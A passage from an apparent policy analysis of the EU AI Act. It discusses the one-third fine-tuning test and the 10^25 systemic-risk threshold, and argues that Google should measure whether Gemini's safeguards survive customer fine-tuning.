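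This is a good defence of the threshold as a rule for customers. An insurer that accidentally weakened Gemini's refusals would gain little from writing a systemic risk assessment, since it can't inspect the weights and has no weapons experts. Google's duties then matter more, because no one else has to consider how the tuned model affects severe risks. The Commission could keep the one-third test and state explicitly that a provider who sells fine-tuning must measure how well its safeguards survive it.

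The Commission has said that it may change its approach as technology develops. The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is under more immediate pressure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models could soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had, however, listed a review among the year's priorities. A higher threshold would spare smaller models from rules meant for the most advanced ones. It might also remove the Flash models, the Gemini models that customers can tune, from the systemic-risk class.
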